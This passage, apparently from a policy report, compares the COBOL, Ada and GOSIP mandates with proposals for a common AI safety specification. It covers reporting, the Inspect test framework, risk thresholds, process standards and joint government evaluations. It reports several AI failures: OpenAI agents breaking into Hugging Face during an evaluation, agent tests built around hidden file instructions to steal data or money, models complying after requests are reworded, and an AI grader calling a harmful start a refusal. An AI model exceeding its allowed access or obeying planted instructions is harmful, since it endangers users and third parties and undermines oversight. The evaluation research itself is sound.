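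The Defense Department compared existing languages with a list of requirements and found none that met them all. In 1977 it hired four companies to draft a new language, and in 1979 it chose the design that became Ada, by a team under Jean Ichbiah at Cii-Honeywell Bull. Experts from industry and universities commented on the drafts, partly because the department hoped that civilian programmers would adopt the language too. Ada became a military standard in 1980 and a national one in 1983.

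### From a memo to an act of Congress

In June 1983 Richard DeLauer, an under secretary of defense, ordered projects to use Ada for all new mission-critical software, mainly for weapons and command systems. The order took effect in stages during 1984. It was based on a draft instruction that the department never finalised. A 1987 directive replaced it and extended the requirement to all other software, unless another approved language would cost less over a system's life.

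Congress thought too many projects were still using other languages, so it passed a law requiring the department to write all its software in Ada from June 1991 "where cost effective", unless a designated official granted an exemption. GAO's *Programming Language* (1991) reprints the law.

Ada thus had more legal force behind it than COBOL had in 1962, but the rule was much harder to enforce. The COBOL rule applied only to manufacturers, while the Ada rule required the department's own project managers and contractors to write in Ada. Officials had to watch hundreds of projects instead of a dozen or so manufacturers, and they had no complete list of those projects. When GAO asked in 1987 which projects were using Ada or planned to, the department and the services identified 123. By the following March, the auditors had learned of 75 more.

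### Good tests, late compilers

Ada compilers faced stricter testing than COBOL ones, with more than 3,000 tests and no allowance for known faults. The Ada standard also allowed no subsets or extensions, so buyers did not have to deal with different levels of the language.

Strict tests were little help to projects that could not get a usable compiler. Few Ada tools existed when the rule took effect in 1984, and the National Research Council described the early compilers as "large, slow, unreliable, and expensive". The Navy had no Ada tools for its custom-built computers until late 1988, so it did not require managers of those projects to apply for waivers. Like the COBOL tests, the Ada tests did not measure speed. In some weapons and sensors that had to react within milliseconds, Ada programs were too big or too slow, or could not control the timing of their tasks precisely enough, so engineers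 wrote those parts of the software in assembly language.

The department also paid for much of the early work. Of the 100 projects GAO examined, 23 existed to study Ada, demonstrate it or build tools for it, at a cost of about $190 million. Manufacturers had paid for most of the COBOL compilers.

By 1997 Ada compilers were as good as those for comparable languages. But many organisations had evaluated Ada in the mid-1980s, rejected it and invested in something else, and were unwilling to reconsider it. The main rivals were C and its successor C++. C compilers were easier to write and sold in larger numbers, so they usually appeared first for a new microprocessor, while Ada compilers were often last.

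Ada lost ground to C++ quickly. *Ada and C++*, an Air Force study (Mosemann, 1991), reported that 223 American universities taught Ada and only four taught C++. The C++ figure looks too low, and the study came from an office committed to Ada. Even so, when the National Research Council's committee checked job advertisements in two newspapers in 1996, C and C++ each made up more than 23 per cent of the languages and tools mentioned, and Ada less than 3 per cent.

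### Why so few projects asked for a waiver

A manager who wanted to use a language other than Ada needed a waiver, usually from a very senior official. Between 1984 and 1987 the Air Force received five requests for major programs and approved them all, and the Army approved four of the ten it received. The Navy received 43 requests for software on commercial computers, and by July 1988 it had approved 23 and refused two. The National Research Council heard of only 31 more approvals between 1992 and the time of its study.

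Full compliance would have produced many more requests. In 1994 only 33 per cent of the department's mission-critical code in conventional high-level languages was in Ada. Another 37 per cent was in other approved languages, and 22 per cent was in C. Some of the non-Ada code was older than the rule, and programmers could go on maintaining old systems in approved languages. These reasons account less well for the C, which had never been on the approved list.

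The National Research Council concluded that many projects had ignored or manipulated the waiver policy. Other managers feared that requesting a waiver would make them look bad, although officials granted most requests and these fears were largely misplaced. These managers used Ada where it was a poor choice. Some projects, for instance, passed up good tools for designing screens because the tools did not produce Ada. The council also thought that officials lacked the expertise to evaluate as many requests as they would have received if everyone had followed the policy.

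Developers who evaded the Ada mandate faced no obvious penalty. According to Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996), neither Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary in charge, nor any other Pentagon official had cracked down on those who used other languages without a waiver. The services also interpreted the policy differently. Until June 1991, the Navy accepted any approved language for its information systems, while the Army and Air Force required Ada. Managers had much the same short-term reasons to use another language as COBOL programmers had to use extensions.

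### Did Ada produce better software?

The case for the mandate rested on quality. The National Research Council collected these figures for defects per 1,000 lines of code:

| Type of software | Ada | C | C++ | Fortran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers and programming tools | 0.10 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Embedded weapon systems | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | – |
| Military information systems | 3.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 | – |
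| NASA flight engineering | 2.10 | – | – | 4.80 |

The top row comes from a 1995 study by Stephen Zeigler of a project with more than a million lines in each language. A line of C can do slightly more than a line of Ada, so he also counted lines per feature and found 109 in Ada and 94 in C. With this correction, C had 5.9 times as many defects as Ada (6.8 × 94/109) instead of 6.8 times as many, and each feature cost 1.37 times as much in C. Zeigler found that neither harder tasks nor weaker programmers could explain the gap. His programmers were unusually experienced, though, so other teams might not have gained as much from Ada.

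Other evidence was less favourable to Ada. NASA first credited the language with large savings from reusing code, then got similar savings in Fortran by working the same way. Its Ada programs still had fewer than half as many defects as its Fortran ones. One set of data on telecommunications software showed slightly fewer defects in C++ than in Ada for the same amount of functionality. Boeing used Ada for 60 per cent of the systems on its 777 airliner and found no correlation between the language and the number of problems. Zeigler and the NASA group thought working methods mattered more than the language.

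Mosemann's study examined when a project might justify a waiver to use C++, and found no compelling reason to grant one. In final testing, Ada projects averaged one error per 1,000 lines and C++ projects averaged three. But C++ cost $55 per line and Ada $65, a difference the study attributed to lighter paperwork on commercial projects. The study covered 153 Ada projects and only 23 in C++, and its introduction ruled out any challenge to the department's commitment to Ada.

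The National Research Council's committee judged that Ada reduced defects but that the evidence for lower costs was weaker, which seems fair. The Defense Department could have settled the cost question by measuring costs from the start, but in 1989 GAO could not find any project designed to assess Ada's long-term savings.

### How the Ada mandate ended

A trade association of aerospace companies, whose members had benefited from Ada, wanted the Defense Department to let developers choose their programming language. A National Research Council committee wanted to keep the mandate for what it called warfighting software, such as weapon control and electronic warfare, and it had a good reason. The department bought systems one at a time and paid most attention to the cost of each, so a bidder could win with a cheap but fragile design, and program staff often lacked the expertise to reject it.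 The committee recommended dropping the mandate for areas such as finance and logistics, where the department could buy commercial products written in other languages.

The committee also told the department to spend about $15 million a year on Ada tools and training or drop the requirement. The department was then planning to cut its support from $10 million a year to almost nothing by the end of 1997.

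In *Use of the Ada Programming Language*, Paige (1997) ended the requirement to use Ada for all software on 29 April. Projects were to choose a language on engineering grounds, with Ada as one of the candidates, and no longer needed a waiver to use another language. Paige apparently gave his reasons in an email that Gwinn reposted to an internet newsgroup. According to the email, the mandates had not worked for weapons, command systems or business systems, except where he had personally forced the matter. If the email is genuine, he was too harsh about weapons, because the department had nearly 50 million lines of Ada in its mission-critical systems, more than in any other language.

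### GOSIP and the internet protocols

Computers on a network need protocols, which are shared rules for exchanging data. Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) was an international family of protocols designed to connect computers from different manufacturers. It divided the work into seven layers, from the physical cable up to applications such as email. The Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP) specified which OSI protocols federal agencies were to buy.

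NIST issued GOSIP as FIPS 146 in August 1988. From 15 August 1990, agencies had to specify it when buying network products with equivalent functions. Its aims were much the same as those of COBOL's founders. According to NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), GOSIP was meant to make different manufacturers' systems work together and to cut costs by widening the choice of suppliers.

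Manufacturers were slow to deliver GOSIP products. In April 1991, eight months after the rule took effect, NIST could say only that products "are or soon will be available from major vendors". The first version of GOSIP covered email and file transfer, but agencies did not have to specify GOSIP's protocol for logging in to a remote computer until October 1992. The testing rules were also late. Kailey listed the federal standard for GOSIP conformance tests as still proposed in April 1991.

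Agencies already had an alternative in TCP/IP, the internet protocols, whose development the Defense Department had funded. According to History of Computer Communications, an online history, the shortage of OSI products and the confusing range of OSI protocols encouraged agencies to buy TCP/IP, which they knew would work. In 1987 even the Corporation for Open Systems, an industry group set up to promote OSI, chose TCP/IP for an internal network because Sun Microsystems did not yet support the OSI protocols.

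An agency could comply with GOSIP by buying OSI software and still do its work over TCP/IP, because the standard let agencies buy other network products in addition to GOSIP "for the indefinite future". This did not require a waiver, which was hard to get. The head of the agency, or a senior official acting for the head, had to find that compliance would harm the agency's mission or cause a major financial loss that savings elsewhere in government did not offset. The agency then had to notify two congressional committees and publish the waiver. Figures for how many agencies bought OSI software but worked over TCP/IP are hard to find, as are counts of GOSIP waivers.

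At the request of the White House budget office, NIST set up the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel to reconsider the policy. In its announcement, NIST acknowledged that OSI had fewer commercial products than the internet protocols. When NIST asked for comments on changing the policy, it reported that the panel had concluded in May 1994 that no single family of protocols met all the government's needs. NIST's *Profiles for Open Systems Internetworking Technologies (POSIT)* (1995) removed the requirement to specify GOSIP and encouraged agencies to use any open, voluntary standards.

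The original decision to require OSI was more reasonable than it now looks. OSI had international backing, and Datapro (1991), a publisher of guides for technology buyers, still expected GOSIP to give agencies a newer and more capable set of standards than TCP/IP. Agencies may have wasted money on OSI products, but the government got much of what it wanted. Because many manufacturers also supported TCP/IP, agencies got networks that connected different makes of computer.

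### Which conditions seem to matter?

| | COBOL | Ada | GOSIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's share of the market | Largest computer owner, but probably well under half | Dominant software buyer at first, then a shrinking share | No reliable figure |
| Working products when the rule took effect | A few slow compilers | Few, slow and expensive | Some, but fewer than for TCP/IP |
| Cheaper rival spreading | None with many users | C, then C++ | TCP/IP |
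| Who had to comply | Computer manufacturers | The department's projects | Agencies buying networks |
| Way out | Manufacturer had to show that COBOL was unnecessary | A waiver, or ignoring the rule | Buying other products as well |
| Result | Nearly every manufacturer supplied it | Common in weapons, rare outside defence | TCP/IP displaced it |

A large share of the market helped a mandate succeed, but it was not enough. The best evidence is the 1987 Ada directive, which covered two quite different markets. In weapons, the Defense Department was the main customer and could buy little commercial software, and Ada became the most common language. In payroll, logistics and similar systems, the department was one customer among many. It had only about 8 million lines of Ada there, and COBOL was still more common. The comparison is imperfect because the department had designed Ada for weapons.

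Poor early products did not doom a mandate either, since COBOL spread despite its slow early compilers. The wait for good products hurt Ada and GOSIP more because people could use C or TCP/IP in the meantime. Every program or network they built that way made a later switch more expensive. A cheaper rival that already works therefore looks like the most serious obstacle among the conditions in the table.

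An easy way to avoid a mandate matters most when there is such a rival, since people otherwise have little reason to use it. A mandate's success also depends on who has to comply. A purchasing officer can check whether a manufacturer offers a compiler much more easily than the Pentagon can check which language each contractor is using. Similarly, a government would find it easier to apply a safety specification to a few AI developers than to every office that uses their models.

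Three cases cannot prove any of this. If the government's share, the products, the rival and the way out are each rated favourable or unfavourable, there are 16 possible combinations, and these cases cover at most three. Both failures had a strong rival and an easy way out, so we cannot tell which did more harm. The computer industry also changed a great deal between 1960 and 1990. A mandate that succeeded against an established, cheaper rival would be strong evidence against the argument. One place to look for such a mandate is NIST's *Withdrawn FIPS Listed by Number*, which contains well over a hundred former federal standards, including ones for magnetic tape and modems.

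## What could a common AI safety specification cover?

The COBOL specification defined which programs a compiler must accept and, mostly, what each program must do. An AI safety specification would have to cover trained models that people can ask anything, so it could not list every correct reply. It would instead have to standardize selected parts of the problem, and some of these would transfer between developers far more easily than others.

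### Why a model's behaviour is harder to specify than a language

A tester who runs the payroll program knows in advance what the net pay should be. But if someone asks an AI model how long anthrax spores survive in soil, several differently worded replies could all be good. A vet with a sick herd needs a full answer, but a little more detail about growing and handling the spores might help somebody make a weapon. Specialists may disagree about where to draw the line.

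The COBOL standard also let manufacturers decide some results, but testers could list those gaps and work around them. With an AI model, though, most questions have no agreed answer.

Testing only a sample of COBOL was tolerable because a compiler applies explicit rules. A compiler that multiplies 40 by 2.50 correctly will almost certainly multiply 41 by 2.60 correctly. An AI model learns its behaviour from examples, and it may refuse a dangerous request but comply when the user rephrases it.

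Suppose evaluators pick 300 dangerous requests at random and the model refuses them all. If p is the share of all such requests that it would answer, the chance of this clean result is

(1 − p)^300

which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.01. The evaluators can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. At that rate, a million dangerous requests would get 10,000 answers. People who want a weapon also do not choose their requests at random. They keep rewording them until something works.

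### The five layers

A specification could cover any of five layers, from the words developers use to the way they run their companies.

| Layer | What it would fix | Nearest COBOL counterpart | Portability between developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and reporting format | What terms mean and what a developer must report | The four divisions of a program | High |
| Test interface | How software sends a task to a model and records the reply | The environment division | High |
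| Test content | The tasks and the rules for scoring them | The federal test programs | High for the tasks, doubtful for the meaning of the scores |
| Risk thresholds | The results that oblige a developer to add safeguards or stop | None | Low so far |
| Management process | Who assesses the risks, when, and with what records | None | High |

The federal levels of COBOL described features that a buyer could ask for, so they are only a little like risk thresholds. A High compiler was a more complete product, whereas a model that crosses a risk threshold needs more protection. The last layer has no counterpart in COBOL because the government asked only whether IBM's compiler worked, not how IBM organised its compiler team.

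### Vocabulary and reports

The European Union has gone furthest towards a common report. Its AI Act puts legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can choose to follow, is a way to show that they meet these duties. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, whose possible harms the Act calls systemic risks.

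A developer that signs this chapter promises to send the EU's AI Office a report before putting a model on the market. The report must include every evaluation result relevant to the systemic risks and explain how the developer ran and scored the tests. It must also describe the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort used to bring out the model's full ability. Finally, it must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that outsiders can judge the results for themselves.

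A programmer reading an unfamiliar COBOL program knew where to find the description of its files. A regulator could likewise know where to look in these reports, even if the models had little in common. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

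Signatories also have to write a safety framework, which explains how they assess and limit the risks of all their models. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template that anyone may copy, with example wording and headings that run from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release.

Shared headings help little if developers use them to mean different things. OpenAI has to report under both European and Californian law, which use different terms for the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore defines "systemic" risks to include the "catastrophic" risks of the Californian law. A common vocabulary would save each company from having to reconcile the terms itself.

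A common specification could define what counts as a success in a capability test. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Lena, 2026) describes how OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra, on the cautious assumption that the model could have done the tasks it refused. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 20 and refuses 50. Its capability score is 80 per cent if refusals count as successes, 30 per cent if they count as failures, and 60 per cent if the evaluator leaves them out. A specification could settle which method to use in one sentence, and developers could follow it with almost no extra work.

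### The interface for running tests

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released a free framework called Inspect in 2024. An evaluator writes a test once and can then run it on models from many developers. A simple test looks roughly like this:

```
@task
def lab_questions():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("questions.json"),
        solver=generate(),
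        scorer=model_graded_qa()
    )
```

The dataset holds the questions and the guidance for marking them. The solver obtains the model's answer, and the scorer uses a second model to mark it. The evaluator starts the test with a command that names the model:

```
inspect eval lab_questions.py --model developer-a/model-1   <- changes
```

To test another developer's model, the evaluator changes the name at the end. A COBOL programmer did much the same when naming a new computer in the environment division. Inspect can also run longer tasks in which the model uses tools, for example to write and run programs in an isolated computer environment.

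This layer is already fairly portable, and no government had to require it to be. Inspect needs only a small piece of connecting software for each developer's service, which is far less work than writing a COBOL compiler. Developers also sell access to their models through broadly similar interfaces, because customers want to use the models with their existing software. METR moved to Inspect from its own testing framework, Vivaria.

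Some differences between developers remain. One developer may let users set how long a model reasons before it answers, while another offers no such setting or measures the length of reasoning differently. A developer's service may filter questions before they reach the model, so the evaluator tests the filter and the model together. Inspect is shared software rather than a formal standard, but early COBOL had no formal standard either.

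### Test content

Signatories of the European code must run evaluations that are at least state of the art, but they choose the tests, so two developers could both comply without running any of the same ones. The code's examples range from sets of questions to human uplift studies, in which researchers compare what people can do with and without the model's help.

There are good reasons for leaving the choice open. Models improve so quickly that a test can become too easy within a year. Published questions may also end up in developers' training data. When a COBOL manufacturer fixed whatever failed in the federal tests, the compiler usually got better, but a developer that trains a model on the test questions may improve only the score.

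Another problem with tests for biological weapons is that a good question can itself contain dangerous information. The code allows for this by listing "proxy evaluations for classified materials" as an example. Evaluators replace the secret task with a safer one and have to argue that success at the safer task predicts success at the secret one.

NIST has worked on testing methods rather than prescribing test questions. In 2025 it began writing early drafts on testing and on documenting models and data, to give to private standards bodies. In January 2026 it published a draft guide to choosing and running automated benchmark tests and reporting the results. This approach seems sensible, because a rule for reporting results can remain useful after a particular test is no longer used.

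A common specification could still include some content, such as a secret set of tasks that a trusted tester keeps and regularly replaces. It is harder to say whether the scores would mean the same thing for different models. The open-ended testing that the code also requires could never be common, because its purpose is to find behaviour that nobody expected.

### When does help with biological weapons become too dangerous?

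Developers use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) described how risk tiers could work across the industry. Each tier would correspond to a certain amount of expected harm, and any model in it would need a set list of precautions. No common list exists yet, so developers write their own.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025 version) both have two thresholds for weapons of mass destruction.

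| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | High | CBRN-3 |
| Who gets the help | People with a basic relevant technical background | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as a science degree |
| What they could do | Create known biological or chemical threats | Create or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| How much help | "Meaningful", compared with the tools available in 2021 | "Significant", with no baseline year in the definition |
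| Upper threshold | An expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could make a threat with laboratory equipment and no human help | The model would substantially help a moderately resourced state programme that has its own experts |

The lower thresholds are similar, but a model could reach one without the other. A model that helped a novice make a known pathogen but not spread it would meet OpenAI's definition but arguably not Anthropic's. The upper thresholds differ more. A model that greatly sped up a government's work on an existing weapon could reach Anthropic's, but would not reach OpenAI's unless it also produced something new or worked without people.

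The measured increase in risk also depends on the baseline. Suppose novices can complete 10 per cent of the steps towards a weapon with the tools of 2021, 25 per cent with the free AI models of 2026, and 40 per cent with a new model. The new model adds 30 percentage points compared with the 2021 tools, but 15 compared with the 2026 models. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline year, which avoids the problem that if evaluators always compared a model with the latest alternatives, each one might look only slightly more dangerous than the last while the total danger kept growing.

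In practice the two companies acted alike. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections for CBRN-3, though it had not established that the model had reached that threshold. OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach High, and in July it treated its ChatGPT agent as if the agent had reached that level. Both decisions were precautions, so they do not show that applying the two definitions would lead to the same classification with more evidence.

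The definitions also keep changing. Anthropic replaced its policy in early 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared eight developers' thresholds with the European code, but it listed no frameworks for three of them, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, so they had nothing to compare.

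The code standardises the form of a threshold but lets each developer set the level. For the main risks, signatories must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also allow a safety margin, for instance in case their tests failed to bring out the model's full ability. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that developers define the tiers in advance, so that they cannot adjust their tolerance for risk just before releasing a model. The constraint is real but loose, because a developer may update its framework as long as it records how and why, and so could raise a tier between one model and the next.

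Thresholds can still affect what a company does. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, which meant it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's own rules then required stronger safeguards. But another developer with a similar model would have followed a different definition, or none.

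### Standards for the management process

A process standard covers what an organisation does rather than what its product does. The best-known one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. An organisation that follows it adopts an AI policy, makes named people responsible, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, audits its own work and corrects what it finds. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified.

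NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also from 2023, is voluntary guidance with a similar purpose. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. OpenAI cites both documents as influences on its own governance framework. Both are highly portable, because they suit a bank that uses AI to assess loans as well as a company that trains the largest models. The tradeoff is that neither contains a test that a particular model could fail.

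European standards have more legal force. Under the AI Act, a product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform once the EU lists the standard in its Official Journal. The authorities then have to prove that the product breaks the law, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve as the harmonised standard for the Act's rule on quality management because its aims and definitions did not match the Act's, and asked for a new standard.

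According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The two bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August.

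One standard, on quality management, was ready by October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July that it "changes everything". That was premature, because the presumption of conformity depended on the standard's listing in the Official Journal, which Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates to 14 October. The standard on risk management was still a draft out for comment in May, when CEN-CENELEC circulated *AI Risk Management* (2026). Outsiders have also found the drafting hard to follow, and in November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

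The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that the late standards were meant to support, and it names the delay as one reason why complying had become a heavier burden than expected. Most high-risk uses now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as machinery, has until 2 August 2028. The US Defense Department, by contrast, demanded COBOL compilers without waiting for a national standard. It could do so because a poor compiler mostly wasted time and money, while a company that breaks the AI Act can face heavy fines.

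None of these standards covers the risk that a general-purpose model helps somebody build a weapon. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for such models. It points developers to the code of practice instead, and presents it as a comparable tool. Only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, although Martino Lena writes that signing the code does so too. According to the code itself, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

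Much of the code is also about process. One commitment covers who inside a company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out four roles a developer must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is sound. The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Companies with almost any structure could do this, whatever kind of model they train.

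### Are process standards enough?

Some people would conclude that only process standards are portable at present. A developer can keep its risk assessment procedure when it replaces a model, but it may need to rewrite a test. Regulators can also ask every developer for a risk assessment without first agreeing on how much biological knowledge is too much. The first European standard to be finished was the one on quality management, which fits this argument, though a single standard is weak evidence.

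The claim is too strong, because developers can already share tests through Inspect, and a common report could work with any model. It is more accurate for the layers used to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Developers share methods for making that decision but haven't agreed on the answer, and process standards are portable partly because they don't specify one.

The main objection is that a developer can follow a good process and still release an unsafe model. Suppose a developer's next tier for biological weapons applies only to models that can run a whole laboratory without human help. The developer tests its new model carefully, finds that it falls well short, completes every section of the report and releases the model. That model could still coach a novice through making a known pathogen. An auditor who checked only whether the developer had set a tier, tested against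 it and kept records would find nothing wrong.

The European code offers some protection against this. A developer has to justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, so the AI Office could reject a tier as far too high. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But the office has no common threshold to apply, so it would have to show case by case that a developer's tier is too high.

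Martino Lena doubts that developers disclose enough for the office to do this well. She argues that a company can meet the code's requirements "while disclosing little", because it decides what is relevant and how to describe it. She proposes that the office keep a public list of the judgements developers make, such as how to count refusals or when to stop testing, and that each developer explain its choice on every one. Regulators could then see which companies were outliers. This would improve the reports with modest extra work, but developers would still be free to make bad choices as long as they explained them.

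Recent experience supports the objection only in part. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had published a safety framework and signed the European code, so the incident shows that a company with such documents can still have a serious failure. But the objection assumes that the company followed them faithfully, which the incident does not show. OpenAI responded in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* with plans to secure its research environments and expand its monitoring. By November, its account of its process, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covered models still in research as well as released ones. A process standard that required companies to investigate failures and change their methods would at least make this kind of correction routine.

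A shared threshold for a few of the worst risks would answer the objection more directly. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has called for something similar, with agreed limits that no developer would cross until it had shown that its safeguards were adequate. The company argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. It wanted the first check to examine how well people can monitor a model, but it did not propose where the threshold should be or what a developer would have to do to cross it.

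## Can one safety test give comparable results for different developers' models?

An agreed limit on dangerous capabilities would work only if a score meant the same thing for every developer's model. The federal COBOL testers could mostly take this for granted, because each test came with its expected result. People who evaluate AI models must make several choices before they get a score, and each can raise or lower it.

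### From a question to a score

Suppose a government institute wants to know how often a model gives useful help with making a chemical weapon. Its record of the test might look like this (the settings are invented):

```
model:          developer-a/model-1, version of 3 November
system prompt:  "You are a helpful assistant."
tools:          web search, Python
token limit:    2.5 million
temperature:    0.7
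attempts:       10 per task
grader:         model-2, with written marking rules
score:          share of attempts marked as useful help
```

The institute has to record the exact version because a developer may update a model without changing its name. The system prompt is the standing instruction a model receives before the user's question, and a model told that it works for a chemistry company may answer questions it would otherwise refuse. Tools such as web search can supply facts the model lacks. The token limit is the amount of text, counted in pieces of words called tokens, that the model can use before the evaluator stops it.

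Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. At most settings the same question can get a different answer each time, so evaluators repeat each task and decide how to count the results. A model that succeeds at a task 30 per cent of the time scores 30 per cent on average, but has a 97 per cent chance of passing (1 − 0.7^10) if one success in ten attempts is enough. Counting any success suits a test of dangerous capability, because someone making a weapon can keep trying. The average is a better guide to what an ordinary user will get.

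The grader, a person or another AI model, then marks each answer. If an answer warns that the requested act is illegal but then explains how to do it, the marking rules must specify whether that counts as a failure. COBOL testers also made choices, such as which compiler options to switch on, but the correct answer to 40 times 2.50 was the same whatever they chose.

### What governments found when they tested together

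Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). It was previously called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026). Members held three joint testing exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and later in 2025, mainly to improve their methods rather than to rank models.

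The third exercise gives the best measurements of how much settings matter. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how British, Australian and EU evaluators gave two openly available models, labelled E and F, the same hacking puzzles, 79 from a set called Intercode and 40 harder ones from Cybench. Each model got ten attempts per puzzle, with a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The evaluators then changed one setting at a time.

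| Change | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | Average Intercode score fell by 39% | Little effect |
| Token limit doubled | Almost no gain | Almost no gain |
| Two alternative prompts that asked for more reasoning | Intercode score fell from 67.5% to 62.0% and 62.8% | Fell from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8% |
| Bash or Python tool removed | Fell, most sharply without Bash | Fell slightly |

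In the joint analysis, only the effect of temperature on Model E was statistically significant. (The exercise's closing summary attributes this effect to Model F, apparently by mistake.) The choice of puzzles mattered far more than any setting, since Model E solved 67.5 per cent of the Intercode puzzles but 10.5 per cent of those in Cybench. Still, a modest effect can change a comparison, as Model E's lead on Intercode was 11 points with the standard prompt and 6 or 12 points with the alternative prompts.

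The models were also treated less equally than the common settings suggest. Model F's other sampling settings excluded unlikely words and Model E's did not, which may be why temperature affected Model F less. Faults in the test environment, such as missing files and failed connections, occurred in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. In one puzzle, the instructions misnamed a file, which alone caused four out of ten attempts to fail. A more capable model could probably have worked around most of these faults, but they may have made Model F look weaker than it was.

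Repeating the puzzles was essential. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. The uncertainty in the scores shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

The other half of the exercise tested the safety of two more models, A and B, working as agents, meaning that they used tools to carry out tasks. They got 156 tasks in each of nine languages, all involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Model A behaved safely in 33 to 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and Model B in 14 to 35 per cent. In English the scores were about 57 and 24 per cent, a gap much too large to be chance. A test of this size can separate a much safer model from a much less safe one, but it cannot rank two similar ones, because a gap of two points would come down to about three tasks.

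A model can also score well because it is not very capable. In some tasks, a file contained hidden instructions to steal data or money, which the model was supposed to ignore. The Canadian evaluators found that both models, especially Model B, did better in Farsi than in English when the user's own request was harmless. They suspected that the models had failed to follow the hidden Farsi instructions, and they expected safety in Farsi to get worse as the models improved. For the same reason, a weak model from one developer could outscore a stronger and more careful model from another.

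### How far can evaluators trust the grader?

Two AI models also graded the agents' work, and people then graded it independently. One AI grader disagreed with the people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The AI graders usually gave more lenient grades. One wrote that an agent had begun a harmful task but still graded the agent's response as an outright refusal.

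Disagreement was lower in the February 2025 exercise, which used conversations instead of agents. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. The highest rate of disagreement was 18.9 per cent, in Japanese. The Japanese team published its full counts for 400 prompts, without saying which model was which:

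| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people marked unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, also marked unacceptable by the AI grader | 41 | 11 |
| Failure rate according to people | 20.3% | 7.5% |
| Failure rate according to the AI grader | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| Share of failures that the AI grader missed | 49% | 63% |

The AI grader ranked the two models correctly and never rejected an answer that people accepted. But it missed at least half of the failures, give or take one, and it missed a larger share of Model 2's failures than of Model 1's. The human graders could see the AI's verdicts, which may have influenced them, so the real disagreement could be greater.

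Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. Human graders in the third exercise disagreed about whether an agent could send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. In the earlier exercise, a Korean reviewer changed their mind about an answer on a second reading.

### Why a refusal rate can mislead

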